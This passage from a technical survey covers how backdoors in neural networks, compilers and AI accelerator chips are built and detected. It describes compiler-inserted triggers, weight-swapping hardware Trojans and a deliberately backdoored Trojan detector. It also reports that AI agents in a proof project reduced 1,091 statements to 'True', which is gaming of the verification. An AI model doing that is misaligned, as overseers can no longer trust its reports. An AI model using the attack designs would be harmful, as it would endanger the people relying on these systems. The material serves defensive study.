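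Human reviewers often miss changes to a network. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added section. A program that lists the differences would do better, but it needs a known design to compare with. Compilers also merge operations, so even an untampered compiled model differs from the original in many places. An attacker can spread the trigger logic across several layers so that no single part looks malicious.

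How much a reviewer can see depends partly on how the developer runs the compiler. TVM can produce either a readable list of top-level operations or a single block of machine code. Clifford and colleagues chose the single block for ImpNet because it makes the original structure harder to reconstruct. A buyer could ask for the list, although an attacker could still hide code inside one of its operations.

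Compiling each layer separately would also hinder ImpNet, because the compiler would never process the network's input and final output together. But the attacker could still pass the trigger to the last layer by having each layer copy it into an unimportant part of its output.

If the buyer has only the compiled file, a decompiler may recover a readable model. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that recovered nearly identical versions of 12 compiled networks. It also recovered models from eight quantized files, and these behaved very similarly to the originals. However, a recovered model could behave very similarly on ordinary images and still lack the trigger check.

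### Checking each compilation instead of trusting the compiler

Translation validation is an attempt to prove that the output of one compilation computes the same thing as the input. *ForTress* (2026) describes how George Necula applied the idea to an optimising compiler in 2000, comparing programs before and after each stage. A later tool checks LLVM, a framework used to build many compilers, and has found many errors.

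Translation validation tries to prove that a compiled program gives the same output as the original network on every input, including inputs nobody has thought to test. A program compiled by ImpNet will always match the original network in tests on ordinary images, but the proof fails because the outputs can differ when an image contains the trigger. In principle, translation validation can therefore find a trigger that would take longer than the age of the universe to guess.

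Large networks are hard to check mainly because they have so many operations. Zulkifli and colleagues built a tool called Scalify, which places both versions in one structure and uses rules about equivalent operations to merge parts that it can show compute the same thing. The check succeeds if the final outputs merge. Scalify verified a language model with 405 billion parameters within minutes on an ordinary machine. It also found 17 of 19 known bugs and five new ones in Amazon's software. One bug put values in the wrong order, which gave wrong answers without an error message.

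Scalify comes with a list of rules, and developers can add their own. Emerge, the tool presented in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026), finds rules by running both versions of a model and looking for matching values. It showed that the two versions matched for five language models, taking between 11 seconds and about six minutes for each.

Emerge used 86 rules in those checks and formally proved 64 of them. It tested the other 22 with random inputs, mostly because they involved operations whose inner workings it could not analyse. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong results from these 22 rules, but they were looking for accidental bugs. An attacker would hide a trigger in this kind of operation, and random inputs would miss it. Emerge also missed three of 13 known bugs. In two of those cases, the test inputs never reached the faulty part of the program,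 and an attacker would make sure they never reached a Trojan either.

Neither tool would stop every attack from the earlier sections. Both compare descriptions of the network exported by the software framework, so they would miss a backdoor that the compiler added later, while generating instructions for the chip. They also ignore small rounding differences, so a DcL-BD model should pass, because its original and compiled versions are the same in exact arithmetic.

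### Proving the step down to the accelerator

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) covers the later stage, where the compiler replaces part of a network with accelerator commands. Users of its tool, Bolt, rearrange the original calculation to follow the accelerator's loops and state how the data in the two versions correspond. A solver then tries to prove that the results are equal.

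They tried to prove six operations on two open-source accelerators and succeeded with four at the hardware's real size. Three were pooling operations, which summarise neighbouring values, and each proof took five to seven minutes. The fourth, a convolution that adds its results to earlier ones, took nearly six hours. The other two, an ordinary convolution and a fully connected layer, do nearly all the arithmetic in a network such as VGG-16, but the solver succeeded with them only on scaled-down versions of the hardware.

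The fully connected layer also needed 29 rewriting steps and 25 conditions that the user had to supply. A vendor could do this once and reuse the proof for many models, though each proof covers only one set of sizes. A buyer of a closed accelerator could not do it, because Bolt needs a formal description of the hardware. Gaonkar and colleagues knew of only three machine-learning accelerators with a public description. Even with one, the proof applies only to the description, so it would not reveal a Trojan added to the circuit.

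### Compilers that come with a proof

A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code allows. The first version of CompCert, a prominent verified compiler for the C language, took about three person-years to develop. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026) moved its core to the proof language Lean in about six weeks, with one expert directing AI agents. The agents had CompCert's existing design and proofs to work from but still had to prove 4,908 statements again.

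The project's first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 of the statements to "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True", but that proof establishes nothing about the compiler. A reviewer who receives a verified tool therefore has to read the theorem's statement as well as confirm that the proof passes.

The theorem also doesn't cover the program that reads the source code, the assembler and linker that produce the final file, or the ordinary C compiler that helps build CompCert4Lean, so Wang and colleagues still have to trust them. That C compiler could still contain a Thompson-style backdoor, so diverse double-compiling remains useful. For register allocation, which decides where the processor keeps each value, they use translation validation, in which a proved program checks every result of an unproved one.

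Using a verified compiler need not make programs slower. After an AI agent worked on it for 24 hours, the Lean version of CompCert produced programs that ran 11.7% faster than the original's on a set of small tests, and its proof still held.

For neural networks, the chain of proofs is still incomplete. Gaonkar and colleagues mention verified compilers that turn network calculations into C, which CompCert could compile for an ordinary processor. Neither step produces commands for an accelerator, and TVM remains unverified. *TensorRight* (2025) automates proofs for individual rewrites of a network's operations. *TorchLean* (2026) puts the network and the proofs about it into the same language, because otherwise the analysed network may differ from the one that runs.

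### What model scanners can find

Model scanners look for a backdoor without a clean version of the model to compare with. The largest test of them was TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, which published its final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues report that two approaches did best.

A reviewer can use weight analysis to look for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and works well on small networks, especially when examples of clean and infected models are available to learn from. It is less effective on larger networks, because the Trojan affects a smaller share of the weights. It is easier to apply if the supplier adapted a public model, since the reviewer can subtract the original weights and examine only the changes.

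Trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse, searches for an input pattern that makes the model give a particular answer. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. It assumes the trigger is small and consistent, and it works less well when several triggers lead to the same answer.

The table gives the AUC that trigger inversion reached in some of TrojAI's rounds, where 0.5 would again be no better than guessing.

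| Models tested | Date | AUC, by team |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00, 1.00 |

These figures overstate the method's success, because Reese and colleagues list only the rounds in which they considered the method successful, a little over half of the total. Detectors also tended to fit the details of one round and needed a lot of work to handle another type of model.

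If Trojans are rare, even a good scanner can flag far more clean models than infected ones. Suppose a scanner has an AUC of 0.92 and the scores of clean and infected models follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold halfway between the two averages would catch about 84% of infected models and wrongly flag 16% of clean ones. If one model in a thousand were infected, only about one flagged model in 190 would have a Trojan. Some false alarms come from what the report calls natural Trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean network has learned by accident, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts too.

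The perfect scores on language models also need to be read with caution, because every trigger in that round was a fixed phrase that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst of the four did little better than guessing. In a round on question answering, however, less reliable triggers barely affected most detectors.

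Other scanners examine the model file for dangerous code or suspicious operations. Childress and colleagues report that one of them, Guardian, checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Some flagged models appeared to contain hidden branches, but nobody has publicly shown that any of these branches can be triggered.

TrojAI's results do not cover hidden branches, which the programme excluded on the grounds that inspection would find them. Childress and colleagues say that its fifteenth round tested for them, but the final report describes that round as a test of question-answering models with Trojans in the weights.

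Some Trojans in the weights may be impossible to find this way. Childress and colleagues cite Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can alter weights so that no practical computation can distinguish them from clean ones.

A scanner can also check only the file it receives. ImpNet and *FINN-Tro* leave that file clean, and HAMLOCK leaves only a harmless-looking signal in it. Backdoors activated by quantization or compilation are dormant when the model arrives, so a reviewer should scan the converted model as well as the original. However, many scanners need the network's weights and internal values, which a closed compiled format may not expose.

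## What can a reviewer check in the design files and the chip?

A reviewer has to examine the hardware to find a circuit that swaps weights inside the accelerator, because scanning the model file cannot reveal it. The checks a reviewer can do depend on what the supplier has provided.

| What the buyer holds | What a reviewer can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Source code (RTL) | Read it, simulate it, prove statements about it | Somebody has to state exactly what the circuit should do |
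| Encrypted IP core | Simulate it from outside | Nobody can read the logic |
| Netlist | Compare it with the RTL, search it for suspicious structures | Most names and structure have gone |
| Bitstream | Compare it with a rebuilt one, or turn it back into a netlist | Secret formats and encryption |
| Finished chips | Measure power and timing, photograph the circuit | Chips vary, and the buyer may have no layout to compare them with |

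### The golden-reference problem

Most hardware checks compare the product with a golden reference, so they can reveal only differences between the two. Suppose an IP vendor hides a weight-swapping circuit in the RTL of its load unit. The netlist matches the RTL, the layout matches the netlist, and the chip matches the layout, so every comparison passes. If the foundry had added the circuit instead, the comparison between the chip and the layout would fail.

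Research on chip inspection often doesn't consider the original designer as a possible attacker. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that a design is free of Trojans when it leaves the design house, so they exclude dishonest employees, tampered design tools and malicious IP cores. This assumption is reasonable for studying foundries, but it excludes most of the suppliers who could tamper with an accelerator's circuit.

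Golden chips are also hard to obtain. To know that a chip is clean, someone has to either inspect it, which usually destroys it, or have a few chips made at a factory they trust. A chip from the same production run as the one being tested may contain the same Trojan.

A reviewer who suspects the original designer therefore needs a different kind of check. The reviewer can read the source, prove that the design satisfies statements taken from an independent specification, or search for structures that resemble known Trojans.

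### Three checks on a small output stage

Suppose an output stage receives three 16-bit totals, one for each class of sign, and should pass them on unchanged. A Trojan in it adds 1,000 to the "right of way" total whenever the "speed limit" total is exactly −400. In the earlier stop-sign example, the yellow square produced that value, and the totals were 1,100 for "stop" and 500 for "right of way". The Trojan raises the "right of way" total to 1,500, so the stop sign is classified as "right of way".

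In rare-signal analysis, the reviewer simulates the circuit with many random inputs and counts how often each wire switches, looking for wires that hardly ever do. The Trojan has to compare 16 bits with a fixed pattern. A wire that combines four of those comparisons is on for one input in 16, a wire that combines eight is on for one in 256, and the final trigger wire is on for one in 65,536. Over 10,000 random inputs, the trigger wire has an 86% chance of never switching. The reviewer then traces what each rarely switching wire controls. A wire that adds 1,000 to one class's score is hard to explain as part of a normal design.

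Circuits without Trojans also have wires that rarely switch. For example, if the output stage limits totals that grow too large, the wire that activates the limit will rarely switch. In *ADVERSARIAL*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) mention two other common sources of false alarms: test circuits and the cells that switch off the clock to idle parts of a chip. A large design can produce so many false alarms that the reviewer cannot trace them all.

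Formal property checking starts with a statement of what the circuit must always do, such as "each output equals its own total". A solver then tries to prove the statement for every possible input. Here the proof fails, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as the totals 1,100, 500 and −400. The three totals have 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 280 trillion, but the solver analyzes the circuit's logic instead of trying them one by one.

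A formal check finds a Trojan only if the Trojan violates the statement being checked. The infected output stage, for example, still satisfies the statement "The circuit answers within two clock cycles". Popryho and colleagues say that formal methods can replace a golden reference only when the specification covers all allowed behaviour, which is possible for only some kinds of design. Such a specification is easy to write for this output stage, but a whole accelerator also has a memory controller, test ports and power management, and few companies write a complete specification for all of that. A check of only the first 50 clock cycles will also miss a Trojan that waits for the millionth image, and a proof that covers all cycles takes more work.

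Equivalence checking uses a solver to determine whether two versions of a circuit can give different outputs. Engineers usually apply it to the RTL and the netlist. If the synthesis tool added the Trojan, the netlist gives 1,500 where the RTL gives 500, and the check fails. A counter would not help the attacker here, because the checker pairs up the storage elements in the two versions and the counter's flip-flops would have no match in the RTL. But if the IP vendor wrote the Trojan into the RTL, both versions give 1,500 and the check passes.

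### A missing check in a real accelerator

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines one module of NVDLA, an accelerator whose source code Nvidia has published. The module receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and forwards them to the right internal unit. Language-model agents listed what needed protecting, wrote tests and ran them in simulation to find out whether the module checks that the sender has permission.

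The module accepted all 31 test requests. Thirty reached an internal unit with no check of the sender's privileges, and the remaining request had an address that belonged to no unit.

This was a simulation of chosen cases, not a proof, and Hasan and colleagues do not call the gap a Trojan. The gap matters only if the rest of the chip lets untrusted programs send such requests. A reviewer worried about programmable Trojans could still use the same approach, listing every path that can write to the accelerator's internal memory and checking who can use it.

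### Encrypted cores

The design software decrypts an encrypted core internally, then simulates it or turns it into gates without showing the buyer its logic. A reviewer can still run images through the simulated core and compare its outputs with the original network's, but these images will almost certainly not activate a rare trigger. The software also reports the core's size, which means little without a clean version for comparison.

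Further checks need the vendor's help. The vendor could let an outside laboratory read the source under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a hash of each release so customers can confirm that they all received the same core. Matching hashes would rule out a Trojan inserted in only one customer's copy, but not a dormant one that the vendor puts in every copy and programs later.

### Detectors that look for known shapes

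A netlist contains thousands or millions of gates, so reviewers need software to narrow the search. In 2025 the design-software company Cadence organised a contest to find Trojans of ten known types in netlists without a golden reference. Contestants received 30 labelled netlists to learn from and were tested in the final on 60 more, 20 of which were clean.

In *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026) compared the five best teams' methods with two of their own. One was a set of hand-written rules, roughly one for each type of Trojan. For example, one type resets the chip when a particular input value follows another. Its rule looks for a row of more than six flip-flops that store the same input and feed comparison logic ending in a single flip-flop. For the other method, they trained BERT, a small language model, to process the gates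 around each cell like words in a sentence.

| Method | Flagged gates that belonged to a Trojan | Trojan gates found | Clean designs correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 96.5% | 96.3% | 95% |
| Five best teams, average | 86.1% | 91.5% | 70% |
| BERT | 20.4% | 83.1% | – |

(Nader Tehrani and colleagues ran BERT only on designs that they knew had Trojans.)

The last column matters most to a buyer. At the best teams' rate, a company that screened 100 clean cores would have to investigate 30 of them. The rules did better, wrongly flagging one of 20 clean designs, but with so few designs the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Every team also flagged the clean design that the rules flagged.

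The task was also easier than a real review, because the rules were written with the ten types known in advance and the hidden tests used variations on the same ten. Several rules rely on wires from the same bus (a group of wires that carry one number) having related names, which an attacker could change. The contest is good evidence that software can find Trojans of known kinds after synthesis has rearranged the gates, but it provides little evidence about new designs, such as a circuit that swaps weights according to their address.

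Popryho and colleagues tried to avoid depending on known Trojan types. Their tool, ADVERSARIAL, converts the netlist into simple AND gates and inversions, learns which connections are common in that design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are. It needs no labelled examples. Its average AUC over 14 designs was 0.84 in the paper's detailed results, though the conclusion gives 0.81. On average, the top tenth of the ranking contained 60% of the Trojan gates.

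A tenth of a large chip is still a lot to inspect. The largest design had 9.87 million gates after conversion, 171 of which belonged to Trojans. The top tenth, about 987,000 gates, contained 90% of the Trojan gates, or about 154. A reviewer would examine about 6,400 gates for each Trojan gate found, although finding one may be enough, since it leads to the others. On two of the smaller designs, the top tenth contained only 10% and 12% of the Trojan gates, about as many as a random tenth would. The public benchmark designs had no built-in test circuits, which can look a lot like Trojans, so a commercial chip would probably produce more false alarms.

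Detectors such as GNN4TJ, which classifies the data flow in RTL, are the most direct defence against HAMLOCK and its successors. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge in their language-model study that such tools can identify suspicious structures without activating the trigger. However, Popryho and colleagues point out that GNN4TJ needs labelled examples and does not scale to large netlists.

### Language models that read the source code

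If the buyer has the RTL, a detector can use names, comments and complete statements. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models trained on RTL to convert each module and each line into a list of numbers. Small classifiers then predict whether the code contains a Trojan, what type it is and which lines hold it. The dataset has more than 17,000 designs, far more than the contest offered, and covers four main families of Trojan. Identifying the lines saves the reviewer much work, but a detector trained on these four families may miss Trojans of other kinds.

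*Аппаратные бэкдоры — ВСЁ. Новый ИИ-инструмент выявляет их за считанные секунды* (Antipov, 2026) describes VeriChat, a conversational assistant from the University of Florida that searches 28,221 research papers for support before it answers and runs checks on designs that users upload. Its developers hid a Trojan in part of an encryption circuit. After three particular bytes appeared, the Trojan leaked the secret key one bit at a time through a status signal. VeriChat found the extra storage elements, reproduced the leak and proved that the circuit could reveal the key.

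Antipov's headline about the end of hardware backdoors is very premature. The team that tested the tool had also planted the Trojan, and about one in eight of VeriChat's answers to test questions was wrong. Many attackers would also choose a much rarer trigger. Three random bytes match this one about six times in 100 million, so a circuit that received a new random byte on each of 100 million cycles a second would set off the Trojan about six times a second.

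Its method is more promising than the demonstration. A reviewer can rerun a simulation that leaks the key to confirm the leak, whereas a classifier's alarm may be false and the reviewer must still investigate it.

### A detector can contain a backdoor

Buying a trained detector adds another supplier to the chain. In *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra trained a detector that works normally except on circuits that carry the attacker's mark.

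Their detector combines two neural networks. The first looks for Trojans using features on the input side of a suspicious region, such as the number of gates leading into it. The second uses only features on the output side, such as the distance from the region to the chip's outputs. It normally outputs zero and has no effect, but if it detects the attacker's mark, it reverses the first network's classification. The attacker adds this mark by rearranging or adding fewer than 25 gates without changing what the circuit does.

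The experiments used 50 netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of hardware Trojans. The detector was 98.5% accurate on normal samples before the backdoor was added, and the backdoor reached a 100% attack success rate. The simplest version of the second network needed about five changes to the circuit, but its success rate varied by about ten percentage points. A much deeper version needed about 20 changes and then worked consistently.

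The attacker has to control both the detector's training and the circuit it will examine, or work with somebody who does. A buyer can make this harder by running two detectors from unrelated suppliers. Hand-written rules are another safeguard, since a reviewer can read them and they have no weights in which to hide a backdoor.

### What bitstream inspection requires

A bitstream sets the contents of every LUT in an FPGA, the starting contents of its memories and the switches that connect them. To inspect one thoroughly, a reviewer has to work backwards:

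1. Decrypt the file, if the supplier encrypted it. This needs a key that the buyer may not have.
2. Translate the bits into LUTs, flip-flops and wires. Vendors generally keep the format secret, but open-source projects have worked it out for some families, including Lattice's iCE40 and Xilinx's 7-series.
3. Group the parts into counters, adders, buffers and larger units. The recovered netlist has no names, so this takes both software and expert judgement.
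4. Search the result with the same methods as any other netlist. The contest rules that depend on wire names would not work without changes.

A quicker method for a reviewer who has the source is to rebuild the bitstream and compare it with the original. The rebuild must use the same version of the design software, the same settings and the same random seed for placing the circuit. The comparison will miss a Trojan that the design software adds to both copies, just as comparing compiled programs will miss one that the compiler adds to both.

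Some FPGAs also let the owner read the configuration back from a device in service and compare it with the original file, unless the manufacturer has disabled this. A reviewer normally ignores the working memories in this comparison because they change as the device runs, but doing so could miss a programmable Trojan's replacement weights, which are also stored in memory. In the test on the Xilinx accelerator, the researchers loaded those weights by changing the bitstream, so a comparison with the original file should have shown the difference.

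### Power measurements

Every gate that switches uses a little energy, so extra circuitry changes a chip's power consumption. But power consumption also varies from chip to chip, even within the same wafer, because of tiny differences in the size and chemistry of the transistors.

HAMLOCK's three-neuron circuit, for example, adds only 0.013% to the power of the largest accelerator its designers considered. If the power of clean chips of this type varies by 5% (one standard deviation), that variation is nearly 400 times as large as the Trojan's contribution. Measuring the same chip repeatedly reduces instrument noise but not the variation between chips. To see the Trojan as a shift of two standard errors, a reviewer would have to compare the average power of about 1.2 million clean chips with that of as many infected ones.

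Better methods compare a chip with itself. A probe held over one part of the chip picks up less signal from the rest, and two parts of the same chip tend to vary together. The reviewer can also run one image thousands of times while the instrument averages the measurements, because an accelerator does the same arithmetic on every image.

Work on detecting Trojans in accelerators is recent. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (2026) cites an article by Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi, with a 2025 identifier, on detecting Trojans in AI accelerators with machine learning and power measurements. On FPGAs, designers can also build a small voltage sensor into the circuit and train a model to detect unusual readings during inference.

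In *Unsupervised Detection of Ring-Oscillator Hardware Trojans via Autoencoder Power Analysis*, Sarker and Dofe demonstrate such a model on an encryption circuit on an FPGA. They recorded 20,000 power traces from clean designs and 20,000 from infected ones. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, only on clean traces. It reproduced the infected traces much less accurately than the clean ones, which revealed the Trojan.

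Sarker and Dofe's Trojan was a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that switches continuously while it is on. A comparator that waits for one value would leave a much fainter signal. The method also has the golden-reference problem, because they had to collect the clean traces from a design they knew to be clean.

### Timing measurements

A Trojan can also slow a chip down slightly, because an extra wire takes time to charge and a payload often adds a gate to a signal's path. Adding one gate to a path of 40 similar gates increases the delay by 2.5%. The programmable Trojan in the Xilinx accelerator added no clock cycles, but it could still have delayed signals within a cycle.

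A tester measures such a delay by repeating the same operation with a slightly faster clock each time until the result is wrong. The highest speed that works gives the delay of the slowest path involved. *LASCA* builds on an earlier method that compared these delays with a golden chip's, but replaces the golden chip with a learned model that predicts each path's delay from its gates and wires.

This method doesn't require a clean chip, but it does require a trustworthy design. *LASCA* considers a foundry that adds a Trojan to the layout. If the designer had added it, the expected delays would already include its effect. Manufacturing variation can also hide a Trojan, since a 2.5% delay is easy to miss if clean chips differ by 5%. A Trojan that affects only fast paths may not change the highest working speed.

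### Photographing the circuit

A reviewer can use a microscope to find a Trojan even if it never switches on. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works on real chips from four manufacturing generations, whose names, such as 28 nm, roughly indicate the size of the smallest structures.

In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, the researchers altered the design files because they could not alter chips that a foundry had already made. One team made ten changes for each chip, 40 in total among 3.4 million cells, which are ready-made gates or storage elements from the foundry's library. The other team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

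That team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, then photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. The 65 nm chip alone took 4,225 images. Software aligned the images with the layout and cropped out a picture of each cell. Where the layout showed only filler, the software looked for vias, the small vertical connections that working cells need. Everywhere else, it compared each picture with a reference picture of the same cell type.

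| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The team also got 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, few enough for a person to check by eye. One cause was dirt, which affected 161 cells. The university notes that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row on the 28 nm chip.

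This is much better evidence against added circuits than power or timing measurements. A foundry would need dozens of extra cells to add a HAMLOCK-style comparator, and the team found every added cell it looked for.

This method is slow and destroys the chip, which seriously limits its use. Each photographed area measured only one or two square millimetres. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, an accelerator of 100 square millimetres would take about 156 days, although microscopes designed for chip inspection exist and should be faster. If a foundry had put a Trojan in 1% of the chips, a buyer who destroyed five of them for inspection would have about a 5% chance of including an infected one.

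### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to see whether a better microscope would have caught the three missed cells. They averaged up to 50 images of each cell type to remove the effects of dirt and noise, and compared the via positions.

Some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. There were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 40 nm and 90 nm, and none at 65 nm. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. A reviewer could not tell the cells in each pair apart by their vias, even with a sharper image of the same layer.

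To show what an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two buffers and inverters in the 28 nm design of a small open-source processor. The altered processor gave every program the highest level of access. On an accelerator chip with such a processor, any program could rewrite weights in protected memory. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chip. Their Trojan has no trigger, so a simple test of whether an ordinary program can read protected memory would expose it. They say a version with a trigger would require replacing many more cells.

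The designer can remedy this before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software not to use the nine types of cell in the five matching pairs. This made the 28 nm processor 0.013% larger and had similarly small effects on speed and power. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble anything in the layout.

They also wrote a better detector, which checks whether a cell looks more like another type than the one the layout specifies. It found all the changes in the original test, with fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one. Both detectors would still miss some Trojans. A foundry can change a transistor's behaviour by altering the impurities in the silicon without changing the transistor's shape. Special imaging can reveal this, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive.

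### Open designs, trusted foundries and split manufacturing

Some of these problems are easier to avoid than to detect. A buyer commissioning a chip can choose an open design, pay for a trusted foundry or divide the manufacturing between two companies.

| Choice | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open design | Independent reviewers can read the source and test it | Changes by the design software, design house or foundry |
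| Trusted foundry | Fewer people who might tamper can reach the layout and masks | Trojans already in the design |
| Split manufacturing | The first foundry does not see the complete circuit | Trojans already in the design, and tampering that needs little knowledge |

An open design helps most with the golden-reference problem, because the reference no longer comes only from the suspected supplier. But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed it. The module without a permission check was in NVDLA's public source code, and the line that makes it accept every request is easy to read. The buyer also has to confirm that the chip was made from the published files, which again requires equivalence checking and imaging.

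A trusted foundry is one that a government or the buyer has vetted. It may cost more, have less capacity or lack the newest processes, which matter for an accelerator that has to do a lot of arithmetic on little power. It also doesn't protect against a Trojan that an IP vendor has hidden in the RTL, because the foundry would manufacture it along with the rest of the design.

In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second adds the upper wiring. The first foundry therefore cannot easily tell which cells carry the "right of way" score. But it can guess some connections, because designers tend to place connected cells close together. An accelerator's repeated multiply-accumulate units would also be easy to recognise. The two foundries need compatible processes, and a fault introduced by either can ruin the other's work.

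Designers can also fill the empty space in a layout so that a foundry has less room for extra cells. This makes an attack harder, but usable gaps tend to remain, and an attacker who swaps one cell for another needs no empty space.

Few buyers of cameras or cars have these options, because they buy chips that already exist. For a company designing its own accelerator, an open core and a restricted list of cells are the most practical choices. A trusted foundry makes sense mainly when the company expects an attacker, such as a foreign government, to have influence over the factory.

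## What can tests on the finished device show?

A buyer who has neither the design files nor spare chips to destroy can still run the device and check its answers. Such tests are good at finding frequent faults, but they seldom find a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know, unless checking continues after the device goes into service.

### Comparing the device with a software copy

In differential testing, a reviewer runs the same images through the device and through a software copy of the model on a trusted computer, then compares the results. The software copy should be the quantized model. Quantization alone lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy by almost three percentage points, so the original and quantized versions must disagree on at least that share of the test images. If the reviewer used the original model, those disagreements would hide a Trojan that changed one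 answer in a thousand.

Warnecke and colleagues say that a reviewer could expose their programmable Trojan by comparing many of the device's outputs with those of the quantized model, but would still not know the trigger. Once programmed, the Trojan replaces its target weights on every image, with or without the trigger patch. Comparing logits as well as labels should take fewer images, because a replaced weight can change a logit without changing the label, as in the three-class example.

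The difference may still be hard to see. Many of the replaced weights multiply a value that only the patch makes large, and that value may be zero on an ordinary image. The output stage may also round away a small difference. Warnecke and colleagues measured accuracy and success rates but not logits, so the number of images needed to detect the difference is unknown.

HAMLOCK's circuit changes nothing until its trigger appears, so on ordinary images the device's logits match those of the altered model. A buyer who kept a copy of the model from before the hardware company altered it should quantize that copy with a trusted tool and use it as the reference.

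Some devices return only a label. In the accelerators that *FINN-Tro* attacked, for example, a final stage inside the circuit picks the winning class. A buyer who wants to compare logits has to ask for them when ordering the design.

### When should the numbers match exactly?

An accelerator that works in integers should match the software copy exactly, because integer sums are the same in any order. But the copy has to follow the same rules as the hardware wherever the hardware discards information. For example, if the output stage divides the "stop" total of 530 by four, the result is 132.5, which one design might round up to 133 and another truncate to 132. Designs can also differ in how they average neighbouring values and what they do when a total exceeds its register.

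The vendor has to disclose these rules. Once the copy follows them, the reviewer doesn't have to allow for rounding differences, and even one mismatch is worth tracing. If the vendor instead supplies a finished simulator, the reviewer has to trust that too, because a vendor who hid a Trojan in the accelerator could put the same behaviour in the simulator.

The trusted computer can get exact results with ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because that format represents every whole number up to 16,777,216. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) kept all values in their quantized networks below that limit and lost less than 0.5% in accuracy. The last layer of the traffic-sign network adds 1,024 products of 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 16,384, so the totals can reach but not exceed the limit before the bias is added.

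Accelerators that use floating-point numbers still need a tolerance.

### How much do agreeing tests prove?

Suppose the device and the copy agree on n randomly chosen images. If they would disagree on a share p of all such images, the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because complications they had not yet seen could still occur. They recommend it for n above 30.

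If a test on a million images finds no disagreements, the disagreement rate is below three in a million. At thirty frames a second, a device at that limit would still give a different answer about every three hours. The limit holds only if the images are independent. A million consecutive frames from one drive show the same few signs repeatedly, so they provide much less evidence.

As with comparisons of compiled models, the result applies only to images like the ones tested. If a share q of the test images carry the attacker's patch and the backdoor works on 78% of those, it works on 0.78 × q of all the test images, and the tests put a limit only on that product. If no test image has the patch, q is zero and the device passes, however well the backdoor works. In service, the attacker decides how often the patch appears by choosing where to stick it.

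Knowing the style of the trigger helps far more. One version of HAMLOCK sets every value in a 3 by 3 patch to its minimum or maximum. On greyscale images there are 2⁹ = 512 such patches, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 676 positions for each one. A tester could try every patch in every position on two different digits with 692,224 images. The digit accelerator in *FINN-Tro* could process these in about a second.

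Colour makes the search much slower. There are 2²⁷ possible patches, each with 900 possible positions in a 32 by 32 image, so the CIFAR-10 accelerator from the same experiments would need almost two years to test them all. Either search would miss a larger patch or one that works only after a counter has run out.

### Running a counter to its end

To find a counter-based trigger, a test must run enough images to fill the counter, but it doesn't need a particular picture. *FINN-Tro* measured 737,655 images a second on a real board for the clean digit accelerator and 1,995 for the clean CIFAR-10 one. The table shows how long image counters of different sizes take to fill at those speeds and at a camera's usual thirty frames a second.

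| Counter | Images | Digit accelerator | CIFAR-10 accelerator | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1.4 seconds | 8.8 minutes | 9.7 hours |
| 32 bits | 4.29 billion | 1.6 hours | 25 days | 4.5 years |
| 40 bits | 1.10 trillion | 17 days | 17 years | 1,161 years |

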